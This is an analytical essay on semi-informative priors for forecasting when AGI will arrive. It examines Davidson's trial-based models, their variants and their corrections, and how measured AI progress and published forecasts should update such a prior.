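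The central forecast allowed for training compute to grow by 4.3 orders of magnitude from GPT-3's level by 2036. By 2025 the largest known training run had already used 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. The central weights give a 5.7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the forecast includes that growth and training compute then grows 2.5-fold each year. The chance would be 4.8% if compute grew by only three more orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2036, and 7.7% if it grew fivefold each year. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026 and no larger training run by then, the 5.7% falls to 5.2%. These forecasts are similar because about 60% of the weight is still on estimates based on years and researchers, which a surge in compute does not affect.

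## Can research be treated as a series of equal trials?

The central forecast mixes several models, and all of those that allow AGI to arrive treat research as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success. But research accumulates. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, because the field lacked fast computers, large datasets and nearly every method now in use. Researchers in the seventieth year started with everything the first sixty-nine had produced. The work done in 1957 is therefore better understood as an early stage of building AGI than as a failed attempt to finish it.

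The forecaster's estimate of the annual chance of AGI falls with each failure, from 1/300 in 1956 to 1/364 in 2020, while accumulating research should raise it. If machines take over cognitive work gradually, there may also be no single year in which AGI arrives. Davidson calls the assumption of a constant chance unrealistic and lists it among the weaknesses of his framework.

### Edison's filaments

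In an online discussion of Epoch AI's guide to the report, one critic called the first-trial probability useless. The critic could accept a series of trials as a rough picture of research, but not that every trial is equally likely to succeed. The critic argued that there is no clear first trial, and that even if there were, its chance of success would be unrelated to that of later trials. In hindsight, the critic said, the earliest attempts at every invention have essentially no chance, and success becomes almost inevitable once people understand the prerequisites well enough.

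Another participant answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as filaments for his light bulb. If he hadn't come to carbonised cotton, he would have gone on trying materials, each no more likely to work than the last, until he found another that worked or gave up. AI is a goal, not a particular device, so anything that reaches it will count, and nobody can say beforehand which attempt will succeed.

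The critic replied that Edison's search was only the last stage of the work. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without making an electric bulb. When Edison began, dozens of working designs already existed, and the first patent was about 40 years old.

The critic seems right about the history, since equal chances describe a few years of testing filaments reasonably well but not the whole path to electric light. But someone who knows only that nobody has made a bulb yet can't tell whether they live in Edison's time or in ancient Greece. If they average over those possibilities, their estimate for the next few decades might still be close to what equal trials would give, which can be checked.

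### A device for drawing curves

In an appendix to the full report, Davidson argues that one can use his model without believing that research consists of trials. He uses the trials to generate a family of curves, each of which shows how likely AGI is to take one year of effort, two years, and so on. Readers can then judge whether a curve is sensible without thinking about trials. Three judgments determine most of the curve's height between 2020 and 2036: how hard AGI seemed beforehand, how much the failures so far should count, and how fast the inputs will grow. Davidson expects that any other reasonable curve based on the same judgments would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, though he finds his more detailed argument for this only "somewhat convincing". He discusses the objection to trials at greater length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser,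 who reviewed the report.

If the accumulation objection is right, the curve should rise, at least at first, but Davidson's curves can only fall when the trials are calendar years. The next table therefore compares his model with four other shapes. All five give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years, the judgment behind his figure of 1/300, and differ only in how they spread that chance over the century.

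| How the 25% is spread over the first century | AGI by 2036, after 64 years of failure |
|---|---|
| Davidson's model | 4.2% |
| A known, constant chance each year | 4.5% |
| The same share of the 25% in every year | 4.8% |
| Shares that grow in proportion to the years of work so far | 6.4% |
| Shares that grow with the square of the years of work | 6.7% |

All four stay within a factor of two, and all are higher than 4.2%. If early research never had a chance of producing AGI, the probability the model assigned to the 1950s and 1960s belongs to later decades. Taken alone, and with the chance for the century held fixed, the objection is therefore a reason to raise the forecast, though people often use it to dismiss the forecast as too high.

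Other curve shapes could change the forecast more. A curve that put the whole 25% between 2020 and 2036 would give a forecast of 25%, and one that skipped those years would give zero. Davidson sets such curves aside because nobody in 1956 had grounds for singling out a particular stretch of the next century. That is a good reason for a forecaster isolated from the field, but not for one who has followed it and thinks AGI is unusually likely or unlikely to arrive between 2020 and 2036.

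His own comparison fixes the first-year chance instead of the chance for the century, and it contains a mistake. For a flat curve, which gives every year the same share of the original probability, he lists forecasts of 16% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, 5.3% with 1/300 and 1.6% with 1/1000. Those are the chances, as seen from 1956, that AGI arrives in the 16 years after 2020. A forecaster in 2020 has to divide them by the probability still left after 64 years of failure, which gives 44%, 6.8% and 1.7%. At 1/100 the flat curve is therefore five times as high as Davidson's 8.9%, not twice. A curve that assigns 1% to every year reaches a total of 100% in 2056, so it implies that AGI is certain to arrive by then, which nobody who chose 1/100 had in mind. The factor-of-two claim is safer when the chance for the century is held fixed, as in the table.

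### Several achievements

A more realistic picture than a single lucky year is that AGI needs several separate achievements, such as reliable memory, planning and learning from few examples. Davidson calls this the conjunctive model. Each achievement has its own first-trial probability, researchers work on all of them at once, and AGI arrives when the last one is in place. If there are k achievements, independent of each other and equally hard at the outset, the chance that all of them are finished within Y years is

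(Y/(N − 1 + Y))^k

with 1/N as the first-trial probability of each. More achievements make AGI harder, so to keep a 25% chance for the first century each achievement has to be easier. For two achievements, each needs a 50% chance within 100 years, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/100.

| Achievements needed | First-trial probability of each | AGI within ten years, as of 1956 | AGI by 2036, if there is none by 2020 |
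|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1/60 | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 1/16 | 0.01% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 1/2.4 | 0.0002% | 7.0% |

The conjunctive model, in which AGI requires several separate achievements, addresses the complaint that the ordinary model makes AGI in 1957 too likely. If AGI requires ten achievements, the chance of reaching it within a decade of Dartmouth is one in ten thousand. If it requires two, the chance of AGI in the next year starts near zero, exceeds the ordinary model's after about 33 years, and reaches about 1/290 by 2020, compared with 1/364 in the ordinary model. Davidson found that even with a thousand achievements, the conjunctive model's chance exceeds the ordinary model's within 50 years.

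The agreement depends on what the forecaster doesn't know. Take the case of two achievements. In 2020 the isolated forecaster knows that they are not both finished, and nothing more. By the formula, there is a 56% chance that one is finished and a 44% chance that neither is. An unfinished achievement has an 8.9% chance of completion by 2036, so

one left: 8.9%

both left: 8.9% × 8.9% = 0.8%

weighted average: 0.56 × 8.9% + 0.44 × 0.8% = 5.4%

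Nearly all of the 5.4% comes from the possibility that only one achievement remains. Davidson gives the same explanation for his multi-step models, in which the forecaster can't rule out that just one step is left.

A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a hundred independent achievements, but gives it a 25% chance within a century, must think most of them are easy. By 2020 they would expect only two or three of the hundred to be unfinished. If they learned that ten were unfinished, their forecast for 2036 would fall from 7% to less than one in ten million. So the bottom row agrees with the others only because the forecaster is confident that the field has done almost all of the work. Someone who thinks AGI needs a hundred hard achievements should give it less than a 25% chance within the century.

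### When the gaps are known

Davidson also calculates what happens if you know how many achievements are missing. He gives each one Laplace's generous starting probability of 1/2 and assumes that people have worked on it without success since 1956.

| Independent achievements still missing in 2020 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
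| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

If a forecaster can name at least three unrelated achievements that AGI needs and nobody has yet managed, the forecast for 2036 falls below 1%, even with the most optimistic starting value in common use. The chance for the next hundred years falls much less, because there is time for each achievement to arrive separately. A figure under 1% for 2036 therefore doesn't require believing that AGI looked nearly hopeless in 1956, as it does in the low forecast.

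The last condition is the hardest to meet. Davidson points out that the table would be the same if AGI had originally needed a thousand achievements and researchers had completed 997 of them. The model does not use those successes to estimate the chances of the remaining three. For each of the three, it counts only that achievement's own 64 failures as evidence, which Davidson considers an aggressive assumption.

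The steps might not be independent, because one breakthrough could supply several at once. If a single discovery would deliver all three missing achievements, there is only one gap, and the forecast returns to 20%.

Alternatively, the achievements might share a common level of difficulty, so that progress on one is evidence about the others. Suppose all three have the same unknown yearly chance, with Laplace's uniform prior over it. Sixty-four years without any of them then count as 192 failures in estimating that chance, and the probability of completing all three by 2036 falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. But if the original list had ten items and researchers completed seven of them, after 32 years each on average, the probability of finishing the last three by 2036 rises to 2.3%. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the probability, depending on the record of the completed items, which the isolated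 forecaster never sees.

Davidson suggests that a low forecast might be more plausible if people had been attempting the missing achievements for only a short time, say five years, but he did not model this. In his formula, a shorter record of failure makes each achievement more likely, so the forecast is low only if each also began with a low first-trial probability. With three missing achievements and five years of failure, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 38% if each first-trial probability is 1/2, and 3.3% if each is 1/30.

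### One step after another

In the conjunctive model, researchers can work on every achievement at the same time. If each achievement builds on the one before, they cannot start the second until they finish the first, which keeps the early chances of AGI low for longer. Davidson compared a sequential model with his own, again giving both the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years. After a few decades, the two models' chances of AGI in the next year were within a factor of two of each other, and after about 50 years the sequential model's was higher. In a simple case with two steps, the sequential forecast for 2036 is 5.4%, the same as when researchers work on both steps at once.

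A sequence of steps long enough to rule out AGI for most of a century would give a different answer. Davidson does not find it plausible to assign AGI a low probability for more than 60 years merely because it takes several steps. He thinks it would have been unreasonable in 1956 to say that AGI needed too many steps to be finished by 2020. He accepts that anyone who held that view could justify a low forecast for 2036.

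He says he would be excited to see more detailed models, including ones with several alternative routes to AGI. The simplest such model barely changes the forecast. If either of two independent routes would be enough, and their combined chance for the first century is 25%, the forecast for 2036 is 4.4%. Adding more routes of equal difficulty never raises it above 4.5%, because the combined chance becomes almost constant from year to year as routes are added.

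The steps were the main modelling concern of a computer scientist who wrote one of the report's three academic reviews. The reviewer thought it mattered little whether AGI needs several achievements, but that it did matter that they come in order, because a forecaster would have to reset the parameters after each breakthrough. Outside events could also change the chances, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from reaching AGI first. The reviewer suspected that ten clever people would think of many more such factors, and that no list would be complete. Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves out considerations nobody has thought of, and said readers should treat its results as one perspective on when AGI will arrive.

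### Beliefs with a deadline

The model fits poorly with deadlines, whether they are expressed in calendar years or in compute. Suppose you are 90% confident that AGI will arrive between 10^20 and 10^40 FLOP of training compute, but have no idea where in that range. It would be natural to spread the 90% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude, which would put 13.5% below 10^23 FLOP.

A semi-informative prior can't do this. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within t orders of magnitude is t/(M + t), where M is the number of orders of magnitude at which that chance reaches 50%. For the chance to be 90% at t = 20, M must be 2.2. That puts 57% of the probability below 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 used. The forecaster would have given AGI a 75% chance of arriving by the time xAI trained Grok 4, despite starting with no view about which part of the range was more likely.

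Because each failed order of magnitude lowers the estimate for the next, a forecaster who wants to end up 90% sure has to put most of the probability of success on the early ones. Raising the number of virtual successes makes the estimate fall less after each failure, which spreads the probability out. But even in the limit, where failures don't change the estimate, half of the probability falls in the first six orders of magnitude. A forecaster who expects success by a deadline should instead raise the estimate after each failure, as in the log-uniform model.

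Davidson would also accept a normal distribution for such cases, but he thinks one would be unreasonable without a deadline. Its tail falls so steeply that, after 500 years of failed effort, the forecaster would grow more confident of success with each further year, a point he credits to Fallenstein and Mennen. This limits the accumulation objection. It is reasonable to think the chance of success rises while a young field develops its tools, but if the field is still failing after five centuries, the better explanation is that the goal is harder than people supposed.

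He also names eleven other distributions that someone might try, including the gamma and the log-normal, which he believes his framework cannot approximate. (He is mistaken about at least one of them. The Lomax distribution is exactly what his own model becomes when the trials shrink towards zero length.)

### One probability or several?

The economist Robin Hanson, in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), contrasts papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that make the reader dig for them. This contrast is relevant here because the agreement between these models depends on an easily missed assumption, that the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain.

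The computer scientist who reviewed the report called it the most serious attempt to estimate the date of AGI that they had seen, and thought its central estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single number. Their main objection was to giving a single number. You might assign 1/2 to heads both for a coin you know is fair and for one you know nothing about, but it would be wise to bet differently on them. Averaging several models into one forecast hides that difference. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of probability distributions, weight each according to the evidence, and choose actions that keep the worst weighted regret small, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available.

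Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest version, and that comparing decision rules would require estimates of what each action is worth if AGI comes early or late. He gave a toy example of how the two approaches can differ. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally weighted forecasts and far away in the other four. Investing is therefore worth 0.6 on average, compared with 1 for not investing, so someone who maximises the average does not invest. But the maximum regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so someone who wants to minimise the maximum regret invests.

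The weights still matter under the second rule. If the forecast that AGI is near had less than half the weight of each of the others, its weighted regret would drop below 1, and not investing would be the better choice under both rules. The choice of rule affects how to act on the forecasts but doesn't change the trials or the curves.

### AGI by degrees

Every model in the framework requires a yes-or-no answer each year to whether AGI has been developed. Davidson's definition makes that difficult because it also counts a collection of narrower programs as AGI. Such a collection could grow one task at a time for decades. People would then argue about whether it qualified as AGI, and the answer would depend on how many exceptions "virtually any cognitive task" allows.

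The model with a hundred achievements illustrates how much that can matter. If each achievement represents the automation of one kind of cognitive task, with the same first-trial probability of 1/2.4, we can calculate how long it takes to reach different thresholds.

| Kinds of task automated, out of 100 | Median wait from the start |
|---|---|
| 90 | about 12 years |
| 99 | about 80 years |
| 100 | about 200 years |

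The last task takes longer than all the others combined, because among a hundred tasks of unknown difficulty at least one is likely to be very hard. These waits aren't forecasts, and tasks that share methods would be solved closer together in time. But two people who agreed about every detail of the process could still differ by more than a century about the date of AGI if one's definition allowed a single unsolved task and the other's allowed none. Both could defend the same first-trial probability of 1/300 for their own definition, since the reference classes behind it give no basis for distinguishing 99 tasks from 100.

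Gradual arrival also makes the failures unequal. A year that ends with 99 of the 100 tasks automated counts as one failure, the same as a year that ends with none. A forecaster in isolation cannot tell these years apart, because the annual letter reports only that AGI has not arrived. If the 2020 letter had also given the number of tasks left, the forecast for automating all 100 by 2036 would have changed from 7% to 20% with one task left, or to 0.03% with five.

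## How much should such a prior count once AI progress can be measured?

Forecasters can find out what current AI systems do, how quickly they are improving and when researchers expect AGI, all of which Davidson's thought experiment excludes. They can still start from the prior, but they need a way to decide how far to move from it. If the evidence is good enough, the prior may hardly matter.

### What the model leaves out

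Davidson excludes everything about the methods and achievements of AI research. His forecaster may not extrapolate progress, compare AI systems with people or brains, or estimate what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come. He also excludes physical limits, theorems from computer science, and estimates of how much compute AGI needs, though he uses some of these estimates in the biological anchors. The forecaster may know that most experts think AGI is feasible, but not when AI researchers expect it.

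Davidson separates whether such a prior applies from whether it is useful. It applies when the permitted evidence suggests neither a particular duration nor a latest date, and the forecaster is deeply unsure how hard the goal is. By that test, a forecaster could use it for a socialist revolution in the United States, but not for the next British general election, which has a deadline. The prior is useful only if the evidence it excludes is not much better, so it wouldn't be useful for forecasting the next iPhone's release date once Apple has announced that date.

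He says the prior is often not useful because people can directly measure how far they have come and how fast they are going, then extrapolate, as forecasters do with the number of transistors on a chip or American income per person. In 2021 he said such measurements might justify a very low forecast for someone who thought they showed AGI was far off. Five years later, people usually cite measured progress to argue for a high forecast.

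### Are systems still far from AGI?

Davidson thought his own figures were too high for the years just after 2021. AI systems beat humans in many narrow domains, but did not come close to matching them at running a company, writing a novel, being a good parent or conducting scientific research. Progress was fast, but did not seem fast enough to close that gap within a few years. He wrote that how much this should lower the near-term forecast depends on how wide the gap is, how quickly it is closing, how steady the pace will be, and how sure you are of those judgments. He therefore also gave a forecast that rules out AGI by 2025.

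That correction was right about 2021 to 2025, but it is harder to defend for the next few years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. With no AGI by the end of 2026, the central model gives about a 5.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who is still sure that 2027 and 2028 are too early can remove those years, but this only lowers the chance to roughly 4.2%. The excluded evidence can therefore change the forecast by much only if it raises it.

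Even in 2021, most of the further evidence Davidson listed favoured higher probabilities than his model gave. Surveys of AI researchers gave higher probabilities for the coming decades, and Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates how much compute transformative AI needs and when someone could afford it, gave slightly higher ones. The evidence from economic history was ambiguous. AGI could speed up economic growth, and the steadiness of American growth over 150 years is a reason to doubt that such an acceleration is coming. However, several models fitted to the long-run growth of the world economy predict one this century.

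### Updating with odds

Bayes' rule is simplest to apply in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036)/(chance of the evidence if it does not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A forecast of 8% corresponds to odds of 8 to 92, and 50% corresponds to even odds. Raising the forecast from 8% to 50% therefore requires evidence that is 92/8, or 11.5, times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. The table gives the ratio needed from several starting points.

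| Starting forecast for AGI by 2036 | To reach 25% | To reach 50% | To reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (high, end of 2020) | 1.5 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 8% (central, end of 2020) | 3.8 | 11.5 | 35 |
| 5.2% (central, end of 2026) | 6.1 | 18 | 55 |
| 2.6% (calendar years at 1/300, end of 2026) | 12 | 37 | 111 |
| 1% (low, end of 2020) | 33 | 99 | 297 |

The starting date of the prior determines which evidence still has to be counted. The 8% figure dates from 2020, so anyone who starts with it has to count the six years since then without AGI as evidence against AGI's arrival. The 5.2% figure already includes those years, and someone who starts there needs a ratio of 18 from the other evidence.

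A ratio of 18 is a strong claim. The chance of the evidence if AGI is coming by 2036 cannot exceed 100%, so the evidence must have had less than about a 5.5% chance otherwise. Suppose three forecasters start at 5.2% and agree that AI as capable as today's had a 60% chance of existing by now if AGI is coming by 2036. The first gives it a 30% chance otherwise, so the ratio is 2 and the forecast rises to 10%. The second and third give it chances of 10% and 3%, and their forecasts rise to 25% and 52%. All three agree about what AI can do today, and differ only about how surprising that would be in a world where AGI comes later or never.

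In many possible worlds, AGI arrives in 2040 or 2045, and in most of these the AI of 2026 would probably look much as it does now. This limits how far evidence of rapid progress can raise the forecast for 2036. According to Epoch AI, the combined distribution gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2050, which drops to about 8% (7.7%) if one rules out AGI by 2025. Under the same condition, Davidson's figure for 2036 is 4.6%. If you became certain that AGI would arrive by 2050 but learned nothing about when, your forecast for 2036 would rise to 4.6/7.7, or 60%, and raising it further would take evidence about the date.

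### What the measures of 2026 can tell a forecaster

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon devised by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released in 2025. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

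Extrapolating the horizon gives an estimate of when AI will complete half of year-long tasks, but nobody knows whether a system that could do so would be AGI. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate it would reach a year in the spring of 2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026), in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which would bring the date forward to the second half of 2028. The tasks are mostly software work, however, and AGI also has to cover everything that is hard to set as a test. Forecasters therefore need a theory of how the horizon relates to AGI, which they don't need for transistors because there they extrapolate the quantity they want to know.

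The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can show whether progress is speeding up, but it too lacks a score that marks AGI. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

Sarma and colleagues describe one measure that does have an endpoint, a framework by Hendrycks and others (2025). It divides human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Davidson said that this kind of "fraction of progress" would make his prior unnecessary. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029.

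Two data points are a poor basis for a trend. The average can also keep rising while one domain hardly improves, and the same framework found critical deficits in long-term memory. If AGI needs every domain, its date depends on the domain that improves slowest. The framework's designers chose the weights for the ten domains, and different weights would give GPT-5 a different fraction.

None of these measures converts directly into a likelihood ratio. Calculating the ratio requires the probability of the observed result if AGI arrives by 2036 and the probability if it does not, and benchmarks measure neither. A forecaster could have written down both probabilities in 2020, before seeing the results. Estimating them afterwards is difficult because it is hard to say how surprised one would have been, a problem Sempere raised about the first-trial probability.

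### Counting the same evidence twice

The central forecast of 5.2% already reflects the rapid growth in training compute since 2020. That growth also produced some of the improvement in METR's time horizons and Epoch's index, so anyone who starts from the central forecast and treats all of that improvement as new evidence counts the growth in compute twice.

There are two ways to avoid this. One is to start from the central forecast and ask how likely the measured abilities were, given the compute that went into them. Only the information they add beyond the amount of compute should then change the forecast. The other is to start from a forecast based on calendar years, which ignores compute, and count all of the improvement as evidence. That forecast starts at 2.6%, so reaching 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 37 instead of 18.

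Extending METR's trend to 2030 implicitly assumes that developers will keep using more compute. Davidson's compute models already count that growth as further trials, so combining the two risks counting it twice.

The measures also overlap. METR's horizons, Epoch's index and the Hendrycks score track largely the same models, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Suppose each measure gets a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three are treated as independent, the ratios multiply to 27, which raises a forecast of 5.2% to 60%. If they amount to a single observation, the ratio is 3 and the forecast rises to 14%.

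### Current forecasts and their targets

Most published forecasts give AGI a much higher probability of arriving soon than the prior does. They also have different targets. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, runs two well-known questions about AGI, and the figures below come from its July 2026 question list. Davidson's median is derived from his central forecast. The remaining rows come from the RAND survey, except for the forecast by Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil, which *Broad Timelines* reports.

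| Forecast | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | The site's own list of tests | 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | around 2030 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A harder list of tests | 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
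| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Davidson's central model | Virtually any cognitive task, at no more than a human's cost | after 2100 |

The two rows from the 2023 survey show how much the wording matters. Machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably automate all labour, yet the researchers put full automation 69 years later. Some of that gap may reflect the time it takes to deploy a technology, but Sarma and colleagues attribute much of it to framing. They also say that Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, because its questions need concrete tests so that they can eventually be settled.

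The institute's target is the closest to Davidson's. Its experts gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if so. Multiplying the two suggests roughly a 40% chance by 2050, compared with about 8% from the prior, a likelihood ratio of about 8. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is October 2032. The prior gives about 3% by then, so reaching 50% takes a ratio of roughly 30. Even the comparatively cautious experts therefore give AGI a much higher chance than the prior does, though the gap is larger for forecasters who expect AGI within a few years.

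Forecasts add only weak evidence to the capability measures, because the forecasters have seen those measures too. Their record is also a concern, since researchers have found that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, though the data are limited. A median of 2050 is 24 years from 2026, which fits that pattern. The median could equally be too late, since the Forecasting Research Institute said in a separate 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

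### How people have used the model

Karnofsky, whose 2016 forecast gave Davidson his end date, later used Davidson's model as one of several inputs to a new estimate. His 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, which sums up a series of posts, puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A critique, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, notes that only three of the nine in-depth pieces behind the estimate seem to give a quantitative forecast by year: a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's model and Davidson's.

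Those three are less independent than they look. Davidson's evolutionary anchor, which contributes more than a third of his central forecast, uses Cotra's estimate of the compute in evolution, so a large error in that estimate would affect both models.

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed the main timeline models and rated Davidson's the best of the outside-view models. Its median date was after 2100, compared with 2052 for Cotra's model and 2043 for Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records. Forecasts based on judgment tended to match the detailed models or give even earlier dates. Experienced forecasters who could consult both kinds of model therefore seem to have given the outside view little weight, or to have thought the other evidence outweighed it.

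Some people in AI safety thought funders gave this prior too much weight. In one online discussion, a critic wrote that Open Philanthropy and the average funder seemed to expect AGI to take two or three times as long as the median safety researcher did, and suspected that the prior was part of the reason. The critic argued that the prior applies to large engineering goals, that in AI these included passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's), and that the prior had failed to predict success on that test. The critic concluded that funders who accepted that AI had solved the engineering problems behind the test should discard the prior.

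The argument has some force, because Davidson's method might well have given the Turing test the same first-trial probability as AGI, 1/300. After 64 failures, that implies a 0.8% chance of success within the next three years, while a first-trial probability of 1/50 implies 2.6%. If AI did pass the test in those years, someone who gave the two values equal weight in 2020 should now put about three-quarters of the weight on 1/50. Applying those weights to AGI raises the calendar-year forecast at the end of 2026 from 2.6% to about 6.5%. This is a good reason to change an input, but discarding the prior would require several such surprises, or a reason to think that passing the Turing test was most of the way to AGI.

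Another participant in the discussion preferred to argue about AGI directly rather than guess which side was more biased. The AI safety community selects for people who expect AGI soon, but people elsewhere have a motive to avoid sounding like cranks. The value of arguing directly is the better case for setting the prior aside. Two people who disagree about what a much larger training run would achieve can discuss what might go wrong with it and perhaps learn something. They have much less to discuss if they disagree about whether AGI belongs in the same class as steam power.

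Davidson moved in this direction with his 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which starts from an estimate of the compute AGI requires and follows how AI systems speed up AI research before they can take it over. It mainly examines how quickly AI would go from slightly accelerating research to replacing researchers, and suggests this could take only a few years. The semi-informative prior cannot represent that feedback unless someone specifies how fast the effective workforce will grow. But the later model needs many more inputs, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the most uncertain ones, such as how quickly AI can take over research tasks, largely determine the answer. They also say that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model.

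They value the older model for this reason. Detailed models "may share correlated errors", whereas Davidson's draws on the record of technological development more broadly. Many of the detailed models rely on the same data about compute and benchmarks, and most assume that success on tests carries over to work that is hard to test. If that assumption is wrong, they will all be too optimistic together, and their agreement will have given false confidence. (The survey, most of which language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, also says that Davidson's central estimates range from the mid-21st century to the 2030s. His central forecast gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.)

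The calendar-year version is a better check for this purpose than the central forecast, because more than half of the central forecast comes from compute models and so depends on some of the same data. It is still a rough check, since it rests mainly on the judgment that a field like AI research has a one in four chance of success within a century. But it can show how strong the evidence for a more confident forecast needs to be. Someone who accepts that judgment and now gives AGI an even chance by 2036 should be able to name evidence that had less than about a 3% chance of appearing if AGI were not coming by then.
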